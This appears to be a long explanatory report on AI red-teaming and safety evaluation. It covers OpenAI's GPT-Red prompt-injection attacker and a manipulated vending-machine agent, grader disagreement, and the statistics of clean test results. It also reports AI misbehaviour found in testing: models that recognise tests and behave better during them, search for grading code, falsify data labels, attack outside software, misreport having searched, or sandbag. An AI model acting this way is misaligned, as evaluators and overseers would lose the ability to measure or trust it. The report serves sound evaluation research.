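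UK AISI found little sign that models become harder to fool as they become more intelligent, based on data from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan. Differences in the models' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack. Davies attributes most of the improvement in resistance to deliberate investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers and extra training. This would also explain why protection is so uneven, since a classifier for biological misuse does not protect against fraud.

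The attackers have improved too. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

People still find universal jailbreaks too. Staff at UK AISI developed one for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours, and it worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks and will keep searching while the model is in use. The number of GPU-hours doesn't show how long the safeguards would now last against a skilled person.

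### GPT-Red, an attacker trained against its own targets

By December 2025, OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to find prompt injection attacks on its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). In July 2026 it introduced a much larger project, GPT-Red, a model it keeps for internal use and trains to attack its other models. OpenAI started with a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained it further with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a commercial GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues believe this is the largest documented safety training run.

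GPT-Red trains through self-play, so it and its target models learn at the same time. Each round begins with an ordinary task for a target, such as searching the web or editing code. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the target send out private data. GPT-Red tries drafts on the target, revises them based on the results, and submits one final attack. If the attack changes something a real outsider couldn't reach, automated checks give GPT-Red no reward. Otherwise, the target continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the target earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the task.

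Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker with only one target often settled on a narrow class of tricks, so they used many targets with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine targets, attacks that beat one target often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each target's particular faults.

Most of this effort went into prompt injection. GPT-Red also trained on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks for forbidden content, but Wallace and colleagues say it has had less practice with these. *Meet GPT-Red*, an MIT Technology Review article, says the model is weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would have few problems with.

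In *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI says that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier public contest, compared with 13% for the human contestants. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

Some of GPT-Red's lead over the humans comes from being able to test attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did considerably better once it could test and revise. Training improved the results further. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider.

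In a more realistic trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published the results.

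OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and its figures for the result differ widely:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, the version named in the announcement, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself.
- In a rerun of the public contest's scenarios, where the attack comes in material that the agent reads, GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of attempts.
- Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against GPT-5.6 almost 23% of the time, down from over 90% against GPT-5, according to figures OpenAI gave MIT Technology Review.
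- On the attacks and tasks that OpenAI had deliberately kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time, depending on the set.

These could all be true at once because each uses a different selection of attacks. The last is probably the most informative about an attacker with new ideas.

OpenAI produced all the results, and outsiders can't rerun the tests because the company isn't releasing GPT-Red. Secrecy is sensible for a model built to attack other models, but it means readers have to rely on OpenAI's account. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told MIT Technology Review that the self-play approach was good and the results promising. She was giving her opinion of the published results, not replicating them.

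Using GPT-Red to judge GPT-5.6 is also difficult because GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could adjust its attacks during the test, which makes this a better test than a fixed list, but OpenAI had trained it only on targets up to GPT-5.5. A tougher test would first retrain GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, or use an attacker developed independently by someone else. Milad Nasr, the lead author of *The Attacker Moves Second*, is also an author of the GPT-Red paper. Nasr and colleagues had concluded from earlier work on images that training against attacks that adapt during the training produces real resistance, but only to the kinds of attack it includes.

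### What people find and what machines find

The two contests don't establish whether people or machines are generally better at finding attacks. People beat the machine by 100% to 69% in October 2025, but the machine won by 84% to 13% in July 2026. The machine had certainly improved by then, since GPT-Red had far more training for the job. But the contests used different defences and targets, and in the 2025 contest Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any contestant broke it, which favours a crowd of 500.

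Machines are good at trying many variations of an attack. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that once it discovers an attack, it works through the possibilities to find exactly what is most effective. People still find attacks that it misses. OpenAI has begun to combine the two by giving GPT-Red an attack invented by a person and having it generate all the variations. If this works well, a company could have its limited number of experts look for new kinds of attack and leave the variations to machines. Ji thinks it would be useful to know where human testing is needed most, which nobody has yet worked out in any detail.

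Machines may also find new kinds of attack. OpenAI credits GPT-Red with a type of prompt injection that its researchers hadn't seen before. After MIT Technology Review published its story, a team unconnected with OpenAI said it had devised something very similar at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found the attack before the team first wrote about it, but has added an acknowledgement of the team's work to its paper. People and a machine apparently found much the same attack independently, so human attackers can also find at least some of what a machine discovers.

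Both kinds of search depend on what the organisers ask for. Anthropic's contestants had ten questions and a prize for getting the model to answer all of them, so they had little reason to report other faults they found. GPT-Red gets a goal and a place to put its text, usually a single tool result or a few files. Neither kind of search is likely to find a harm that nobody listed, or a weakness in software outside the test, such as the outdated component that Microsoft's team found in a video-processing application.

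Neither search looks for misaligned actions on legitimate tasks. If a target model resisted GPT-Red's attack but deleted something without authorization, GPT-Red would get no reward for exposing the deletion.

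## Scoring the answers, and what a clean result proves

An attack counts as successful only if a grader judges the model's reply harmful. People can grade a few hundred replies carefully, but an automated campaign produces far more than anyone could read, so testers leave most of the grading to software. The simplest programs search for stock refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a successful attack. Classifiers trained on labelled examples sort replies into safe and unsafe. Many testers use a general-purpose language model as the judge. They may give it a long rubric with rules for each kind of harm, or a single line asking for a harm score from one to five.

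Graders can disagree even about simple cases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for fake news and answers with an obviously silly headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that the story is false. A phrase-matching program counts this as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse. A classifier might flag it, depending on whether its categories include misinformation. A person would probably conclude that it couldn't fool anyone.

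### How the grader changes the rate

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 academic papers on red-teaming. Researchers developed their own definition of harm in only five and gave none in 23. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to whichever classifier or judge they used. People graded replies in just 13 papers.

Wan and colleagues then tested how much the grader matters by scoring the same replies with different graders. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the dataset that researchers in their sample reused most, and tried two attacks on two older open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight automated graders scored the 2,080 replies. Wan also used a guideline written beforehand to label by hand all 1,040 replies to the weaker attack, which adds a tuned string of text to each request.

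By Wan's labels, the weaker attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama-2 and 5.0% against Llama-3. The eight automated graders gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight scored 918 of the replies as failed attacks and 10 as successful. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that Wan had judged harmful.

Changing only the cutoff for a success can change the success rate a lot. With one judge that scored replies from one to five, the rate was 4.6% when a score of three or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only a five did. The cutoff made little difference for another judge, which scored from zero to ten, because nearly all its scores were close to one end or the other. Readers can't tell which case applies unless the testers publish the cutoff and preferably the spread of scores. The success rates in the experiment on red-teaming instructions, for example,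 depend on a cutoff of six out of ten.

The choice of grader can change which model looks safer. Llama-2 looked more vulnerable under a classifier built for HarmBench, another benchmark (4.4% against 1.9%), although the gap was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Llama-3 looked more vulnerable under OpenAI's moderation tool (7.7% against 3.5%). Wan's labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier had missed 14 of Llama-3's harmful replies to requests for misinformation, while the moderation tool had flagged many of Llama-3's refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

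All eight graders did score the stronger attack, which suppresses refusals by altering the model's internal activity, at least 58 percentage points higher than the weaker one. A crude grader may therefore be enough to detect a large difference, but companies usually want to know about small ones, such as whether this year's model is slightly safer than last year's.

Some of the disagreement is over what to count. A grader can judge whether the model did what the request said or whether the output could hurt anyone. Wan's guideline used both standards. For weapons and hacking, a reply counted as harmful if it gave steps, even ones that wouldn't work, while fake news had to be plausible enough to do damage. The first standard is enough for testing whether a model refuses properly, but estimating the danger to the public requires the second, which is harder to apply because the grader has to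 know the subject. Wan and colleagues point out that a programmer can tell whether code would run but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

They also acknowledge that one person supplied their human labels, and that the experiment covered only English requests and two models. The exact percentages therefore matter less than how much graders disagreed about identical replies.

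### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. They found red-teaming researchers making invalid comparisons, similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

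In one published study, a method that varies a model's sampling settings had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established attack. However, the new method had 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if its best reply was harmful, while the established attack was scored on one final reply. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. For the same reason, Gray Swan's 15-attack figure for GPT-6 Astra shouldn't be compared with another company's figure for a single attack.

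Chouldechova and colleagues tested how well repetition works without a jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 each of 160 plain requests 50 times, at a setting that makes its answers highly variable. The judge counted at least one reply as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88% against this model and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should at least show that it works better than asking the same question 50 times.

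The choice of requests can also spoil a comparison. Some of the 160 requests labeled harmful were not, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities, so a model that answers the other nine may be behaving as intended.

Repetition matters for safety as well as for fair comparison. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The models' ranking also changed, so a model that looked safer than another on a single answer could look worse after a thousand. A company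 that bans accounts for repeated abuse would probably stop a customer long before the ten-thousandth try, but account bans can't stop someone who has downloaded an open model.

Even when the requests and the number of tries match, errors by the judge can create a false difference between two systems. The rate that a tester should expect to observe is:

observed rate = (share of harmful replies the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

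Suppose two systems both give harmful replies half the time. If the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the tester will measure a harmful reply rate of 60%. If the judge catches 76% of the second system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the tester will measure 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so publishing its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal that its errors caused the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack. They don't object to red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible, since that requires one good example and not a rate.

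### Harmful text and real help

Even a strict judge can rate a reply as harmful when it would be useless to a criminal, because the instructions may be wrong or easy to find with a search engine. Conversely, a series of replies that each look harmless might guide someone through a difficult project.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) objects that red-teaming exercises generally end when the harmful text appears, before anyone has asked whether a person could use it. The paper calls for evaluators to measure uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what existing tools already allow. This requires an experiment in which one group of people works with ordinary resources such as web search, a second group also has the AI model, and the model attempts the task alone. The last condition shows whether the people using the model contributed anything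 or only passed on its answer.

The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead without the two numbers behind it. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% gives a ratio of 5, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives only 2, although the second model helped far more people succeed.

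Such experiments are slow and expensive. Evaluators also can't ask people to build real weapons, so they have to use safer tasks and show that performance on them predicts performance on the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formal measure of how similar two tasks are, but this is still a proposal. Whether the safer tasks are good predictors will be hardest to check for the most serious harms.

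They are also strict about statistics, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. A study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would worry its designers. If it finds no significant difference, the researchers should test whether the results rule out an uplift of that size, because a study with too few participants can easily miss one.

A safety test with zero failures doesn't prove that a model is safe, and the same problem can affect the group working without AI. If none of its members succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. But if the group had only 20 members, their failures would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, so they wouldn't prove that the task is impossible without AI.

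### The rule of three

The uncertainty left by a clean result is easy to calculate. Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently of one another. The chance that one input causes no failure is 1 − p, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

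(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. After no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983 and applies it to red-teaming.

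After 1,000 clean prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were higher, a test of this size would have caught at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Now suppose the true rate is one in 100,000. The chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 prompts is 0.99999^1,000, or 99%. A company would almost certainly get a clean result, release the model, and then see about 100 failures in its first ten million uses. To lower the upper bound to one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 clean prompts.

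Kaur calculates the chance of a clean result for tests of various sizes:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

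AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Test suites of this size can catch common failures but would usually miss one that happens once in 10,000 uses. A failure that rare is a nuisance if the model is rude, but could be a catastrophe if it gives usable help with a biological weapon.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

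An upper bound describes what a test leaves open, but a company deciding whether to release a model also wants to know how far the result should change its view of the risk. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under two competing assumptions. Let p₁ be the failure rate if the risk is high and p₀ the failure rate if it is acceptable. For a clean result on n prompts, the ratio is:

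[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result was equally likely whether the risk was high or acceptable, and so provides no evidence. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly the result favours acceptable risk. Multiplying the odds of high risk before the test by the ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Kaur takes a high rate of harmful answers to be 0.001 and an acceptable rate to be 0.0005, with 520 prompts. A clean result is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77, times as likely under the high rate as under the acceptable one. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should lower the chance of the high rate from 50% to about 44%. That is close to no evidence, even though the company could truthfully announce that 520 adversarial prompts had produced no harmful answers.

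The same test is much more useful at higher rates. If the high rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the ratio for 520 clean prompts falls to 0.07, and the chance of high risk drops from 50% to about 7%. Kaur makes this point against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. A modest benchmark can give good evidence about common harms, and a company can calculate beforehand how many prompts it needs.

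The number of clean prompts needed also depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If it is 100 times as bad, and the two possibilities start out equally likely, the ratio must fall to 0.01 before release makes sense. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts when the high rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, and 92,097 when the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%. She assumes a practical limit of 100,000 independent trials, beyond which a company should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for another kind of evidence.

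If one of 520 prompts produces a failure, the chance of high risk rises from 50% to about 61%, because that result is 1.54 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.001 as at 0.0005. The increase is modest because one failure isn't especially surprising at either rate. But this calculation only concerns how often the model fails. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can give it, and for the most dangerous subjects that may be reason enough to delay a release.

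Red-teamers who adapt their attacks can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the chance that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, one campaign that finds nothing gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed benchmark with failure rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. If the chances are 90% and 85%, the ratio is only 0.67. If both are 90%, the ratio is exactly 1, and the campaign provides no evidence about whether the model is unsafe or acceptable.

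A published success rate of 90% would look equally impressive in all three cases. A test should distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, and its success rate against unsafe models doesn't show whether it can. To find out, red-teamers would have to run the same campaign against a model known to be dangerous and one they have good reason to think acceptable. Kaur says laboratories routinely build dangerous models suitable for this comparison but almost never report how well their testers do against them.

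This also helps in interpreting some jailbreak results. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, so another success does little to distinguish one system from the rest. The time its experts needed is more informative. Nobody won Anthropic's two-month contest, but to judge that result, a reader would want to know how often similar contestants beat a safeguard known to be weak.

Kaur's paper is a preprint by a single author who works for a security company, APIsec. The algebra is elementary, as she says, and anyone can check it with a calculator. She chose the failure rates in her examples, including the 90% and 10% campaign, as illustrations because there are few published measurements of how often frontier models fail. The formulas show what follows from a pair of rates, but a company still has to justify the pair it uses.

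### How the assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Test prompts often aren't, because their writers produce many versions of the same template. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than an independent prompt would. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand prompts then count as roughly 290 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.3% to about 1%. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the correlation always makes a clean result look stronger than it is.

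Human testers create the same difficulty. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need another person, or at least a fresh start. Kaur warns that counting every message as a separate trial is probably the easiest way to misuse her method.

Sometimes a company doesn't publish enough for anyone to make the correction. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that four of 328 test prompts had drawn a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore can't estimate the share of replies that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts that sometimes draw a harmful reply.

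The calculations also assume that the test inputs resemble real use. Kaur compared prompts from two popular benchmarks with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. By her measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real questions. This is unsurprising, since people who design attacks aren't trying to imitate ordinary users. She adds that the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because there is no large public collection of those.

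A clean result places no limit on the failure rate after release unless something links the test to real use. Attackers widen the gap between test results and real use because they search for inputs that work. Running ten times as many of AgentDojo's fixed attacks would have measured their 2% success rate more precisely, but it would not have shown that an adaptive search could reach 96%. Test results would also be a poor guide to real use if the model recognized the test and behaved better during it.

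Rewording a request can change a test's result even when the rewording isn't meant to evade safeguards. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19%. A test using only the original wording would almost certainly have produced a clean result.

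Grader mistakes add to the uncertainty too. If a grader catches only a proportion s of the failures, finding none in n replies limits only the rate of detected failures, and the upper bound on the true rate becomes roughly 3/(n × s). In Wan's experiment, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 harmful replies, so it caught about 56%. If it missed the same share elsewhere, the upper bound after 1,000 apparently clean replies would be a little over 0.5%.

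### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three uses only whether each reply was a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, learn more from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating how likely each prompt was to cause a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even a prompt they nearly always refuse may have a small chance of drawing a harmful reply. The paper calls this chance the elicitation probability.

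They estimate this probability for perhaps 1,000 prompts, take the ten highest values, and convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). The scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test. For example, they can use the worst prompt in 100 and the worst in 1,000 to estimate how dangerous the worst in 100,000 will be.

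To check the method, they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The prompts asked for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is too rough for setting an exact limit, but it can show that a danger is growing with the number of uses even when the test has produced no failures. Across all their forecasts of this kind, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

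Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little computation. But the model might convey the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment counted any reply containing a telltale keyword, and there the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work on more than half of attempts 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues also assume that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and they don't consider attackers who change tactics in response to the model. Their largest check covered a thousandfold increase in scale, while a popular chatbot may handle billions of requests a day.

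Angell and colleagues have since found a way to estimate the individual probabilities from fewer replies. They alter a copy of the model to make it more willing to give harmful answers, collect the copy's replies, and then correct for the change. If the altered copy is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain reply, that reply counts for one hundredth as much. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate a one-in-10,000 chance from 500 replies. But evaluators need the model's weights to use it, so outside testers couldn't apply it to a commercial model without the company's help. Angell and colleagues also tested it only on small models that answer without extended reasoning. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies similar statistics to inputs, concentrating the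 test on those most likely to cause errors and then correcting for that selection.

Outsiders can use another approach because it needs only prompts and replies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a rare failure is by dividing the search for it into more likely steps. They generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme replies, try similar prompts to find even more extreme replies, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, a failure three stages away has a probability of about one in 1,000. They obtained estimates from as few as 200 replies, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So far they have studied only replies that are far too long or repetitive. The random prompts also don't represent what users type, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures shouldn't be read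 as failure rates in actual use.

OpenAI has tried to make the test inputs realistic from the start. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these replies and later compared the counts with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures, though the model was already in use.

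Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed. The biggest error was in forecasting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live product.

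OpenAI checked the forecasts itself, using conversations that excluded business customers, people using the model through their own software, and anyone who had attached a file. A forecast that a company can compare with later events is still more useful than an unexplained assurance that its tests were clean, because if the forecast is bad, those events will eventually show it. Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method with public chat records. Forecasts made that way were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those made with OpenAI's recent data.

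Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 10%. They suggest including more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for that selection afterwards, but this wouldn't help if a new model could do something dangerous that nobody could have asked the old one to do.

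## Models that behave differently when they are tested

Statistical conclusions from a test that finds no problems assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. That assumption fails if the model recognizes the test and behaves better because of it, which makes the model look safer than it is. It also fails if the model deliberately does badly on a test of a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging, and so looks less capable than it is. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer gets credit for an ability it hasn't shown.

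### How often models recognize a test

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model that Apollo Research saw suggest, without prompting, that it might be in a test. It did so in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, according to a talk by Hobbhahn (2025), *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. In a study with OpenAI published in September 2025, Apollo compared an early and a late snapshot from a single training run of an experimental model. The rate of test awareness rose from 2% in the early snapshot to 20.6% in the late one. The late snapshot also speculated about what the grader would reward and regularly searched its files for the grading program.

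Hobbhahn thinks this increase came from reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably became aware of being tested mainly through training meant to improve its alignment. In a small alignment training run, Apollo removed every example that mentioned evaluation, and awareness still rose. Hobbhahn therefore expects this awareness in any model trained with modern reinforcement learning.

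These percentages count only what a model writes in its reasoning, so they are a minimum. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) instead measured whether models can recognize a test when asked. Twelve models judged material from 13 benchmarks, and all had an AUROC above 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so these scores don't measure how often models notice that they are being tested.

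Anthropic's reports on its own models show how hard it is to interpret a model's statements that it is being tested. Such statements became more common during Opus 4.5's training, reaching about the level of Sonnet 4.5, even though Anthropic had used a different training procedure. They were less common in Opus 4.6, but in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's caveat that the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic then noted "concerning hints" of awareness in Opus 4.8. It found significant rates of awareness in Mythos 5, which the model didn't always put into words, and reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models.

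### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Apollo tested this by editing models' reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about being evaluated and decreased when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts. Neither edit changed the behaviour completely. Hobbhahn suggests that the models may have several goals at once, or that deleting a remark doesn't remove the awareness behind it.

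Low rates of misbehaviour can be weak evidence about a model's alignment if the model often recognises that it is being tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Apollo had three days to test a near-final version for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. According to OpenAI, Apollo doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

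Something similar apparently happened with Claude Opus 4.6. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique posted on LessWrong, claims that Apollo couldn't produce meaningful results because the model was too aware of being tested. This is a critic's summary, not a statement from Apollo, and it doesn't establish that Apollo finished an assessment and withheld it.

It is also reasonable to think that a model's stated awareness of a test often doesn't change what it does. OpenAI therefore distinguishes between "metagaming", its term for any reasoning about grading or monitoring, and "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. It tells them apart by reading the model's reasoning, which can't prove what caused the behaviour. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that awareness wasn't distorting Opus 4.6's test results much, but adds "yet",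 implying that this could change.

The dispute over Astra's clean result in the planted-flag test is about this question. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, argues that the situation was contrived and that Astra probably recognized this. OpenAI says Astra's thoughts about grading mostly concerned whether the assigned task was intentionally impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the trap itself, yet attacked it in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Suspicion clearly didn't make Sol behave well overall, though OpenAI's figures don't show whether Sol attacked the trap in the same runs in which it was suspicious.

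Awareness of being tested could even make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But UK AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped.

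### Deliberate underperformance

A company can correct for refusals, as OpenAI did with Astra's virology score, but a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as a mistake. To tell the two apart, testers would need to know the model's true ability, which is what they are trying to measure.

One way around this is to test the model twice, giving it a reason to do badly only the second time. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers gave models data-analysis questions and treated the ability to answer them as a sign that a model could falsify research. They instructed the models to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests so that the models could keep helping users. In one condition, they added a note saying that the model had already answered 10 questions correctly and that any model scoring higher would have its capacity for sabotage removed. A lower score with the note suggests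 sandbagging. The comparison can't catch a model that underperforms in both conditions.

Psychologists use another method, a multiple-choice test, to examine people suspected of faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as chance, so a much lower score suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would average 25 correct answers and get 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 attempts.

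*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested whether below-chance scores would reveal that small language models had been told to underperform. The scores didn't fall below chance, but the models tended to favour one answer position regardless of the question. Testers could look for that pattern, although *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model might imitate a normal spread of answers.

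Other researchers have recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model, but this requires access to its internals. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) suggests that tests with structured, checkable outputs, such as computer code, may be more reliable than multiple-choice questions.

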